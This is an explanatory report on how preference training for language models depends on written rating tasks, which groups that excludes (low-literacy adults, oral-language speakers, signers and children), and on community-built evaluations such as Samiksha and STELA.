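# Eliciting preferences from users who cannot easily give written feedback

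## How preference training works and where it requires reading and writing

Preference-based training adjusts an AI model so that it produces more of the outputs that people judge better. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after those models have learned to predict text. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who judge the outputs, called raters, typically read a request and two answers to it, then mark the better answer.

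Developers use preferences where nothing else can score an answer, for example where software cannot determine which of two poems is better or which explanation is kinder. Comparing answers is also easier than writing them. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

That ease assumes that the rater reads fluently. An adult who reads little may have a firm view on which of two answers about a sick child is more useful but have no way to register it, because the answers and everything the rater must get through to reach them are in writing.

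### From two answers to a trained model

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviews 95 papers and describes a common procedure. Developers start with a language model, often one already tuned on examples of good answers. They generate several outputs for each prompt and pay raters to compare them. Next they fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, higher for outputs that raters would probably like. Finally they adjust the first model, usually by reinforcement learning, so that its outputs score higher. In this last stage the reward model scores outputs that no rater sees, so a gap in the raters' original judgments carries over to the final model.

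In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran a small version of preference training. They used Alpaca-7B to generate five answers to each of 5,200 instructions, then gathered judgments in two forms: a score from 1 to 7 for a single answer, and a choice of "response 1", "response 2" or "equal" for a pair. To save money, they took the training judgments from an AI model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and kept about 6,000 human judgments for checking. After fitting reward models, they replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method called best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score.

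The step from comparisons to scores rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If output A has score rA and output B has score rB, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. To go from wins to scores, turn the formula round: the gap rA − rB is the natural logarithm of A's wins divided by its losses. Suppose A wins 70% of its comparisons with B. Then 0.7/0.3 is about 2.33, the logarithm of that is about 0.85, and A scores 0.85 above B. A 90% winner scores about 2.2 above its rival. Only the gap means anything, since adding ten to both scores changes no prediction.

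In practice a pair may get only one judgment, so developers do not work out win shares pair by pair. They adjust the reward model to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −ln P(winner beats loser). In the 70% case, this leads to the same gap as working from the win share. With a gap of zero, the value is 0.69 for every judgment. With a gap of 0.85, it is 0.36 for each of the seven judgments in ten that favour A and 1.20 for each of the other three. The average is then 0.61, the lowest that any gap gives.

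When raters cannot read the answers they are judging, some will rate them "equal". Bansal and colleagues dropped such ratings before fitting, because this form of training can learn nothing from them, so those raters are missing from the training data. Others will guess. If half the raters guess at random, A's 70% falls to 60% and its lead drops from 0.85 to 0.41, the same result as if good readers had found the two answers closer. Worse, some may pick the longer answer, since they can see length without reading, and then the reward model will favour longer answers.

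Good readers also disagree with one another. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth rater's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side had said "equal". Results from any other group should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%.

The form of the question also affects which answers people prefer. When the same study converted human scores for single answers into comparisons, they disagreed with people's direct comparisons 58% of the time. Some of the disagreement arises because two answers that both score 6 count as "equal", which conflicts with any choice between them. But the raters also seemed to use different criteria, giving denser answers higher scores but favouring accuracy when they saw two answers together. The form of the question also changed how the finished systems ranked. When people compared answers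 directly, best-of-n with the comparison-trained reward model led the starting model by 11.2 percentage points, while the version trained on scores led by 5.3. When people gave scores, the leads were 4 and 5 points, which put the score-trained version ahead.

Lambert objects more broadly that a single score assumes a stable, consistent preference, while real preferences change over time, depend on framing and have several dimensions. The rater's culture and the interface also affect the score. Anyone who replaces a written scale with pictures or speech should therefore expect somewhat different answers, even from people who could have used the written scale.

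### One rating session, step by step

The session starts with a recruitment notice, before the rater sees any output. Kirk and colleagues found that almost all the papers they reviewed used crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, from suppliers such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Surge AI. Someone who wants this work has to find a written listing, understand it and usually fill in a registration form.

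Some studies then ask for consent, typically with a page or more of formal prose about data, payment and the right to withdraw, and a box to tick at the end. This is probably the hardest text in the session and the easiest to pretend to have understood, since a rater can tick the box without understanding any of it.

Raters also have to read instructions. Buyers of preference data and their vendors agree on detailed guidance for every task, which outsiders rarely see. OpenAI did publish its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Lambert describes pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. Raters who cannot read such guidance will apply their own idea of "better". That may be what researchers studying preferences want, but it makes these raters' judgments hard to pool with those of raters who followed the guidance.

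To compare two outputs, the rater first reads the prompt, which may be one line or a whole conversation. An early Anthropic interface, for example, had raters review the full exchange before rating. The rater then reads both outputs, keeping the first in mind while reading the second. This is the most demanding reading in the session, and the rater must repeat it for every comparison.

Recording a preference may require little literacy. A thumbs-up button requires almost none, but a graded scale requires more. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale, from early work on Claude, that has no tie. A rater who could not follow the texts cannot answer honestly on the eight-point scale, because it forces them to prefer one. Kirk and colleagues note that most studies also leave out a "neither is good" button.

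Last, some tasks ask for a reason, a written critique or a corrected version of the output. Only this step requires people to write, though most of the exclusion happens earlier, when they have to read. Lambert calls such written feedback richer but harder to collect, and developers seldom use it extensively, so a study can often drop it.

### Four groups and their size

Low-literacy users are adults who cannot read or write well enough to do a written rating task unaided. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, using UNESCO data, puts adult literacy in 2024 at 88% worldwide and 69% in sub-Saharan Africa. UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* reports that 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy that year, two-thirds of them women.

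For this purpose, 739 million is a minimum, because the indicator counts people as literate if they report that they can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life (Our World in Data, *Literacy rates*, 2026). Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) warns that this does not show whether someone can fill out a job application or read health instructions, and a consent form is closer to those than to a simple sentence. Direct tests find more difficulty than self-reports do. *global literacy landscapes in digital* (2025), a blog post that appears to copy a UNESCO text, reports that 18% of adults in 31 developed countries lack the most basic proficiency in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. The source is weak and the figure combines three skills, but the direction is believable.

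Oral-language speakers are people whose main language has little writing. Nobody has a reliable count of them. Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025), in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, cite an estimate that roughly 3,000 of the world's 7,000 or more languages have an established writing system. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a paper on speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, mentions 2,586 languages for which there is too little information about scripts, but notes that they are not necessarily unwritten. Some mainly oral languages have many speakers. Nigerian Pidgin, which has variable spelling, has over 100 million, according to *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025).

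A language can have an alphabet but few readers. Diarra and colleagues sort mainly oral languages by how many people read them. Swahili and Yoruba have literature for adults and a sizable readership. Bambara, in Mali, and Wolof have fairly stable spelling and some printed texts, but few fluent readers and very few confident writers. Most African languages with a writing system have almost no readers.

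Many of these speakers nevertheless read a second language well. Diarra and colleagues employed ten native Bambara speakers as transcribers. All nine who answered a survey had a university degree, but six had studied written Bambara for less than three years, because Malian schools teach in French. Such people can easily read a notice, a consent form and instructions in French, but have difficulty when the outputs are in written Bambara. Switching the outputs to French removes this difficulty, but the study then measures preferences about French answers.

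Signers are people whose main or preferred language is a sign language. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Frequently asked questions* page estimates that more than 70 million deaf people belong to signing communities, and adds that no official count of deaf people exists. People often use the 430 million from WHO's *Deafness and hearing loss* (2026) instead, but that is the number of people with disabling hearing loss, meaning a loss of more than 35 decibels in the better ear. People who are hard of hearing usually communicate in speech, so using 430 million as the number of signers would overstate the group about sixfold.

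Sign languages have their own grammar and vocabulary. The DC Department on Disability Services' *International Day of Sign Languages* page calls them "structurally distinct from the spoken languages". American and British signers cannot readily understand each other, even though both live among English speakers. The World Federation of the Deaf counts more than 200 national sign languages. Written English is therefore a second language for a signer in Chicago, and some signers read it fluently while others find it difficult. A study cannot simply write the outputs in American Sign Language either, because the existing scripts serve mainly for transcription and none is in wide use, according to a copy of the *FAQs (Frequently Asked Questions)* from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages. Reading outputs aloud, as a study might for low-literacy users who can hear, would not help deaf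 signers.

Children are the largest group. *how many children under 5 worldwide* (2024), a personal web page based on UN population estimates, puts the number of people under 18 in 2024 at 2,413 million, including 647 million under five. That leaves nearly 1.8 billion aged 5 to 17. Many of them read well, but the UN Statistics Division reports that only 58% of pupils reached minimum reading proficiency by the end of primary school in 2019, the latest global estimate. Even children who read fluently fail at the first two steps, because crowdwork sites generally admit only adults and a parent normally has to give consent.

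The table sets the steps against the groups. It is an inference from what each step demands, not a measured result.

| Step | Low-literacy user | Oral-language speaker who reads a second language | Signer who reads the surrounding language with difficulty | Child of primary-school age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment notice | Stops | Passes in the second language | Slows or stops | Stops, through age limits |
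| Consent form | Stops | Passes in the second language | Stops, or the signer ticks without understanding | Stops; a parent must agree |
| Instructions | Stops | Passes in the second language | Slows or stops | Stops |
| Prompt | Stops | Stops if in the main language | Slows | Depends on reading level |
| Two outputs | Stops | Stops if in the main language | Slows or stops; text cannot carry signed outputs | Stops if long |
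| Rating scale | Passes with buttons or pictures; worded labels stop | Passes in the second language | Usually passes | Simple choices pass; fine gradations may not |
| Written reason | Stops | Stops in the main language | Possible, in a second language | Stops most |

These groups overlap, so adding up their sizes would count many people twice. WHO's 430 million includes 34 million children, some of whom sign. UNESCO's adult literacy rate covers people aged 15 and over, while the child population includes everyone up to 17, so a sixteen-year-old who cannot read appears in both figures. A Bambara speaker who never went to school is both an oral-language speaker and a low-literacy user, and instructions in French don't help them. Screening people by asking "Can you read?" will miss many of these difficulties. A graduate in Bamako who never took a course in written Bambara would truthfully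 say yes but struggle to read outputs in Bambara.

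## Whose values current feedback data leave out

If written rating sessions exclude people in the ways described above, feedback datasets should contain few low-literacy users, few people judging outputs in a rarely written language, few signers who struggle with written text, and almost no children. The information developers have published mostly fits this prediction. It is much less clear whether the missing people would have preferred different answers, or whether their ratings would have changed the model.

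### How to check a dataset for missing people

An auditor should first check the rules for taking part, because a minimum age, a required language or a reading test can exclude a group entirely. The auditor should then compare the people who rated with the people who will use the model, and find out which raters the developers later removed, since quality checks often depend on written English. Finally, the auditor should examine the prompts and outputs, because raters can only choose among the answers they are shown.

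To make the comparison, an auditor needs to know how many people from each group to expect. With adult literacy at 88% worldwide, a random sample of 1,500 people aged 15 or over should include about 180 who are not literate. If 70 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people sign, the same sample should include about 13 signers. Finding nobody from either group would be strong evidence of exclusion. A random sample of only 40 would miss signers about 70% of the time, but would miss non-literate adults less than 1% of the time. With so few raters, an auditor has to check the entry rules to learn whether a signer could have taken part.

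Published records often contain too little about annotators to show whose values are missing. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025, covering 2,667 tasks in which people labelled or rated something. Papers reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks, but reported annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0% and their training for 18.7%. Tasks that evaluated model outputs, which most resemble preference rating, were documented less well than tasks that built datasets. An AI model extracted these figures, and on a test set it was about as reliable as human coders. The true reporting rates may be lower, because the study searched for papers that mention annotation prominently.

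Kunilovskaya and colleagues sorted what a paper can report into 26 categories, which make a good checklist. They score each task by the share of applicable categories that the paper fills in. For subjective tasks, they recommend reporting raters' age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and political orientation, but not sign-language use. A single entry for language proficiency also doesn't show whether a rater speaks the language, reads it, or does both. For the four groups here, an auditor would need to add the rater's main language, whether it is signed, whether the rater reads the language of the outputs unaided, and whether anyone under 18 could join. Some people will not want to answer such questions, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against collecting sensitive details where that is unnecessary or unsafe.

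### Who did the rating

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) used public documents to answer the same ten questions about six model families from five companies. The fullest answers are about systems that are now outdated. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 40 English-speaking contractors, 53% of them in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. OpenAI chose them partly for how closely their rankings matched those of its own researchers, so applicants who disagreed with the researchers about what makes a good answer were less likely to be hired.

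The raters for Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data all lived in the United States. About 68% were White and more than 70% had a degree. Anthropic did not select them for agreement, partly because it hoped to get more varied judgments. Llama 2 is the clearest case of literacy as an entry requirement. Meta tested people applying to write example answers for it on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Chalkidis could not establish whether the people who compared outputs also took these tests.

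Academic researchers have since tried to recruit more widely. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific, a website for paid studies, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They matched samples to the census in the UK and the US, then ran separate studies in 33 other countries so that the places with the most crowdworkers would not dominate. Participants talked with 21 models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

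PRISM includes participants from many countries but a narrow range of literacy. All of them spoke English and were over 18. They typed their own prompts, wrote a description of their values and ended each conversation with written comments, which averaged 29 words. The background questions covered age, gender, education, work, marriage, ethnicity, religion, country and English proficiency, but not sign-language use. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans White, Western and educated. A participant from an African country, for example, comes from the part of that country's population that reads English and does paid work online.

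*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. However, all the instructions were in English, and the company that supplied the raters screened them for some knowledge of English. Raters also had to explain many of their choices in written English so that one team could audit the responses from every country. Zhang and colleagues say the results may therefore not represent populations that speak no English.

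The quality checks probably narrowed the group again. Auditors graded the written explanations, and raters who repeatedly gave poor ones were removed. During training, some tasks had only one relevant answer. For example, a request for a science essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and a message about booking a cruise. Raters who failed two of these tests were also removed. Such checks catch people who click at random, but also people who cannot read the answers, and the results don't distinguish between the two. In total, the team removed more than 350 raters for failing quality or performance checks.

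For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues aimed to match the age, gender and education of people who already use generative AI in each country, and the final sample fell well short of these targets. Even a perfect match would have left out most people who cannot use a text chatbot, because they do not yet use generative AI.

Companies now disclose very little about their raters. In a survey of documents up to August 2025, Chalkidis found nothing on how OpenAI hired raters for GPT-4 or later models, or on hiring for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. For Claude 3 and 4, Anthropic states only that outside platforms manage the workers. Google mentions considering gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in "certain" data projects for Gemini, but does not make clear whether these include preference data. Companies may disclose little partly because AI models now produce much of the training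 data, as Meta acknowledges for Llama 3. Outsiders cannot check whether any low-literacy users rated outputs for these models.

Signers are harder to trace than the other groups. Community Alignment did not set recruitment targets for sign-language use, and the rater demographics that Chalkidis summarises do not include it. Signers who read English well could have rated for any of these projects without anyone knowing. An auditor can therefore say only that the records do not identify signers, which is a weaker finding than PRISM's outright exclusion of under-18s.

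### What the prompts and answers leave out

The people who rated Anthropic's 2022 data also wrote the prompts, so the data include no questions from anyone else. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to describe what such data are about. Five researchers assigned one of seven values to each of 6,501 conversations from the Anthropic set. Information seeking, such as asking where to get a flu vaccination, accounted for 37% and wisdom or knowledge for 31%. Well-being and peace made up 6%, and justice and rights 3%. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole set and two others. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and found 84% correct.

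Obi and colleagues conclude that the data underrepresent prosocial and democratic values, but their figures reflect the topics of the conversations more than raters' preferences. If raters had favoured answers that express concern for justice, that value would be more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, but it accounts for 1.76% of both. Wisdom and knowledge accounts for 33.84% of chosen answers and 33.71% of rejected ones. The method may be unable to detect a difference, because the classifier processed at most 128 tokens (word pieces) per conversation, and the chosen and rejected versions generally differ only in the final reply. For people who cannot easily give written feedback, it would be more useful to count the prompts they might bring, such as a request to explain a letter from a school.

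The answers people choose between matter as much as the prompts. Zhang and colleagues classified answers along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. When they sampled sets of four answers from the same model, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one.

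They then tested how this affects training. They used an AI judge to simulate a rater who always prefers the more traditional answer, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on its choices. When the candidate answers were ordinary samples from one model, the trained version gave the more traditional answer in 49% of comparisons with the original, so training had changed nothing. The figure was 56% with PRISM's answers from 21 models, and 81% when one model wrote all four answers together after being told to represent diverse values.

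A developer could recruit people missing from current feedback data, show them four nearly identical answers and wrongly conclude that they want nothing different. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check whether the answers differ enough to reveal a preference. Its method picks out recognisable features of the answers, such as humour, and separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. The paper compares seven datasets and finds that Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while raters in the Anthropic data and PRISM disliked them. This could reflect different people or different settings, since someone who enjoys a joke on Reddit may not want one from an assistant. For low-literacy users, the first check would be whether the answers vary at all in length and difficulty.

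### Whether different raters produce a different model

The most direct test is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating, not distances on the five-point scale.

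The team then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings led to emotional awareness scores 4.9 points higher than training on conservatives' ratings, and training on White participants' ratings led to scores 4.6 points higher than training on Black participants'. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

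The choice of raters can change a model, although these effects are modest. They were also easier to find in this setting, because all the prompts concerned gender and the answers came from a model without safety filtering. The same people would probably disagree less about recipes or bus timetables.

Ali and colleagues found that how developers combined ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, while training on the majority view cut it by only 0.158. The 0.084 difference is more than twice the effect of switching from men's to women's ratings. Raters disagreed even within groups, where inter-rater reliability for toxicity ran from 0.33 to 0.44 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A majority vote can also remove a small group's view after the group has taken part, so an auditor should check how developers handled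 disagreement as well as whom they recruited.

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied nine reward models that developers had already trained. They used PRISM's ratings to form pairs of answers and counted how often each model preferred the same answer as the rater. For each characteristic, they then measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

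| Characteristic | Gap in agreement across the nine reward models (percentage points) | Models with a statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Age (adults only) | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 |

Existing reward models fit people in some regions worse than others. The evidence is weaker for differences by education and English proficiency, the nearest stand-ins for literacy and language. Both are also poor stand-ins, because everyone in PRISM could do the task in written English. The gap between the best-fit and worst-fit groups tends to grow when some groups contain few people, which may explain why large gaps for English proficiency often fail the significance test. The tests also appear to treat every comparison as independent, although each rater supplied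 many, so even the significant results may be somewhat overstated.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as if it belonged to various groups, then scored the answers with reward models. Answers written as someone from the United States had an average score of −5.30, compared with −5.92 for Africa and −6.10 for Latin America and the Caribbean. This is weak evidence about real people, because the reward models scored GPT-4o's impression of them.

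### What the evidence supports for each group

The studies above give much better evidence that members of the groups discussed here are missing from the data than that they prefer different answers or that their ratings would change the model. People who argue for including a group often don't separate these three claims.

| Group | Absent from the data | Prefer different answers | Would change the model |
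|---|---|---|---|
| Low-literacy users | Strong support: the tasks require reading and often writing | Not tested; education differences are small and concern people who read | Not tested |
| Oral-language speakers | Strong support for judgments in a seldom-written language; some speakers may have rated in English | Indirect support from regional gaps, measured in English | Not tested |
| Signers | Likely for those who read with difficulty; unknown for the rest | Not tested | Not tested |
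| Children | Strong support in PRISM; likely elsewhere, given crowdwork sites' age limits | Not tested; age differences concern adults | Not tested |

The evidence for the second and third claims is about differences in country, gender, politics, ethnicity, religion and age among adults, not differences in the ability to give written feedback. This evidence makes it plausible that ratings from signers or low-literacy users would also shift a model, but we cannot use it to predict the direction or size of the shift. Weighting cannot fill the gap either, because it only increases the influence of people already in the data.

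### The case that preferences are mostly shared

Alongside Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers in a local language. Preferences varied widely within each country, but the spread was similar across countries. The two dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey, which asks about God, abortion and national pride, but they did not in this survey. If nationality predicts so little about what people want from a chatbot, the same might be true of literacy or deafness.

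The same survey did find a difference between countries in how often people chose Llama's ordinary reply, which was the fourth answer in each set. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, when random choice would give 25%. The main analysis left out these cases. The countries looked alike in the values people favoured, but not in how much they liked the standard product. The reason could be style, length or translation. These aren't values in the survey's sense, but they all affect whether an answer is useful.

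A related objection is that language ability matters more than values. On this view, a low-literacy user and a graduate want much the same answer about a sick child, but only the graduate can read it. Developers would therefore do better to spend their money on speech and translation than on new preference data. The results from Li and colleagues give this some support, since the gap for English proficiency was larger than the gap for education in eight of the nine reward models. But the gap for religion, which is closer to values, was larger than the gap for English proficiency in seven of them. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because the characteristics divide people into different numbers of groups and PRISM includes nobody who could not manage written English.

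The objection is probably right for many factual requests, but even then a user's abilities can affect which answer is better. Someone who has to listen to an answer cannot skim it, so they may prefer a short one. Ratings from fluent readers would not reveal that preference.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would give the same pairs of answers to three groups: fluent readers who read them, fluent readers who hear them, and low-literacy users who hear them. If the two listening groups agree with each other and differ from the readers, the difference comes from hearing the answers instead of reading them, and developers could learn much of what they need from fluent readers who listen. If the two listening groups choose differently, developers will need ratings from low-literacy users.

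## Agreeing the questions, consent and pay with a community

Developers usually choose the prompts, the answers to compare and the rating scale before they recruit low-literacy or sign language users. These users can then say which of two answers they prefer, even if neither deals with anything they would have asked. Participatory design involves them earlier and gives them a share in the study's decisions. They and the developer first agree on the questions and on what the developer must do with the responses.

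*CALMA* (2025) proposes a way to find the values that matter in a given setting. It separates the choice of axes, meaning the values on which to judge a model, from people's positions along them. A pairwise comparison collects only people's positions on axes that somebody has already chosen, even if only by deciding which answers to show.

### What the answers will count for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension role, they apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so the designers can overrule them freely. In the evidence role, their judgments give the designers a reason to change their minds about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, their decision binds the developer because of whom they represent, even if the developer disagrees. Coyne compares such a group to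 a "mini-legislature".

Suppose a chatbot tells a mother, in Bambara, how to treat her child's fever. A rater who applies the designers' judgment checks the answer against company guidance. A nurse gives evidence about whether the dose is right, and mothers give evidence about which version of the answer they would follow. A panel with authority could decide that the chatbot should not give this advice at all.

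| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What disagreement means | May raters alter the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Probably error | No, though they can report unclear ones |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Someone is probably wrong | They can correct mistakes in them |
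| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Would people here find this offensive? | Part of the finding | Yes, before rating starts; later changes make answers hard to compare |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Normal; a rule agreed beforehand settles it | Yes, and the developer cannot quietly change them back |

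The last column is an inference from the roles, since Coyne does not discuss who may rewrite the questions.

A project can announce one role for its raters and then run checks suited to another. Screening InstructGPT's raters for agreement with OpenAI's researchers made sense, because OpenAI said openly that it was aligning the model to those researchers' preferences. In a study of signers' preferences, the same screening would remove the people whose views the developer lacked. Coyne also warns against claiming that raters had authority when the designers kept control, because this shifts blame for bad outputs onto the raters.

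Coyne recommends deciding separately, for each kind of judgment, what role people's answers should play. Their answers should serve as evidence on facts and community standards, and carry authority on political controversies. Designers should mostly decide style, because the product is theirs. That is reasonable for tone, but less so for length and vocabulary when users have to listen, because designers need evidence of whether listeners can follow an answer.

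It is hard to give small groups authority over decisions. Signers would be outvoted in a national sample, so a panel deciding about signed outputs should be made up of signers. The developer also has to agree to be bound by the panel's decisions. If it won't, it should tell people at the first meeting that it will listen to them but make the decisions itself.

### Samiksha: a health test built with Indian communities

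Samiksha, a pilot that ran from June to August 2025, put much of this into practice. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot, in which three organisations tested health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Karya, which offers paid digital work to low-income people in India, recruited the workers. The Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public input into AI, designed the community side, and Microsoft Research India advised on method.

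The researchers first interviewed representatives of five Indian civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which already ran chatbots. They planned to ask for sample questions with ideal answers, but soon switched to looser conversations. The organisations could spare a few hour-long sessions but had no time to write or score answers. From the interview notes, the researchers drew eight themes, such as maternal health and care of older relatives, and added a catch-all category.

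The organisations also described good answers, but the study's design limited their influence. They wanted a chatbot to start by asking for details, because people often leave out important ones. But Samiksha scored a single reply to a single question, so it could not reward a model for asking. The organisations also disagreed. One accepted slightly optimistic reassurance if the chatbot also sent the user to a clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. The researchers reduced all this advice to four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

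Karya then paid 15 native speakers, five for each language, to write questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. They could skip topics. Many of their questions were as much about families as medicine. One asked what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed a newborn immediately but hospital doctors prevent it. The workers wrote 810 questions, though the examples they were given influenced them, and one about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites. They also adapted 780 questions from a real chatbot's logs, but the researchers dropped these because many made little sense outside the original conversation. Relying on invented questions probably made the test less demanding than real use, since Hamna and colleagues found that such questions tended to be less urgent.

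Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, answered the 810 questions. Coyne's evidence about preferences comes from judgments of these answers by 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions. For single answers, they chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for each criterion and explained each choice in a voice note. For pairs, they picked the answer they personally preferred, or "not sure", and explained why aloud. Coordinators showed them what a detailed explanation sounds like but gave no guidance on which answer to prefer.

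Workers criticised answers more freely once training had corrected their belief that they, rather than the chatbot, were being tested. People with little schooling may be even more likely to mistake a rating session for an exam, so a coordinator should explain the task again after a run of favourable ratings.

### Where people and AI judges disagreed

The researchers also had two AI models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, judge the same answers. In direct comparisons, people preferred Qwen3 overall while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M, and this difference appeared in each of the three languages. Sarvam-M agreed with the people and ranked Qwen3 above itself. The people and both models ranked Llama last. Replacing the human raters with GPT-4o would therefore have changed the winner.

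Average scores for single answers gave roughly the same order under all the judges, even though the judges agreed little on particular answers. The AI judges gave nearly everything close to full marks. Their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's. Agreement with people was weakest on helpfulness, at 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Sarvam-M.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, using 14 AI judges and 2,430 pairs of answers. Agreement beyond chance was 0.445 among the AI judges and 0.128 between the AI judges and people. However, Samiksha merges its human ratings into one set, so nobody can tell how well the people agreed with one another. If they often disagreed, no judge could have matched them closely.

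Mukherjee and colleagues avoided this problem by using a second Indian dataset, in which three people had rated every answer. On whether the language was acceptable, two people's scores correlated at 0.36, while a person's and an AI judge's correlated at 0.21. On whether the answer met checkable requirements, the correlations were much closer, at 0.47 and 0.42. Human inconsistency therefore doesn't explain the whole gap on subjective questions. Averaging scores from more AI judges doesn't close the gap, because the judges tend to give similar scores.

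The medical adviser people prefer is not necessarily the safest. Samiksha's raters said accuracy was hard to judge, and Hamna and colleagues recommend separate criteria for experts.

### Whom Samiksha missed

Of the 15 people who wrote the questions, ten had an undergraduate education, four a graduate education and one a high school education. All used AI chatbots regularly. They were aged 19 to 36, so the questions about old age came from younger relatives. Hamna and colleagues do not report the education of the 11 raters who joined later.

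The work favoured people who read and write easily. Question writers typed into shared spreadsheets, and raters could explain their ratings aloud but apparently still had to read the answers. A project can recruit through an organisation for low-income workers, consult groups that serve poor and rural communities, and still include almost nobody with limited literacy. The civil-society representatives said that their own observations could not replace those of users.

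The pilot has since grown. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reports more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and six subject areas, with over 100,000 human evaluations. Experts now check a sample of the community's ratings. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports more than 20,000 questions in four areas, perhaps because it counts a different stage. Adding languages will not bring in low-literacy users unless the tasks change too. For instance, a coordinator could record spoken questions during a clinic visit, and recruiters could set a target for including people who cannot read a short paragraph unaided.

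### STELA: discussing answers in groups

Samiksha collected each rater's view separately, while *STELA*, a Google DeepMind study (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), had people discuss chatbot answers together. The researchers ran eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States from four historically marginalised communities: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Participants first spent about half an hour reading six to nine short dialogues, rating how appropriate each was and writing their reasons. They then discussed the dialogues for 90 minutes with a moderator and rated them again in private.

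The researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, including one that a chatbot should not assume anything about a user's identity unless the user has stated it. The community rules put more weight on impartiality than the rules developers had written for Claude, Llama 2 and DeepMind's Sparrow. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the labels the researchers gave STELA's rules, 4% for Sparrow's and none for the other two. Harmlessness accounted for 11% in STELA and between 31% and 73% in the developers' rules. These percentages are based on few labels (ten for impartiality in STELA), and the dialogues were all about biased or hostile speech, which makes people likely to raise fairness.

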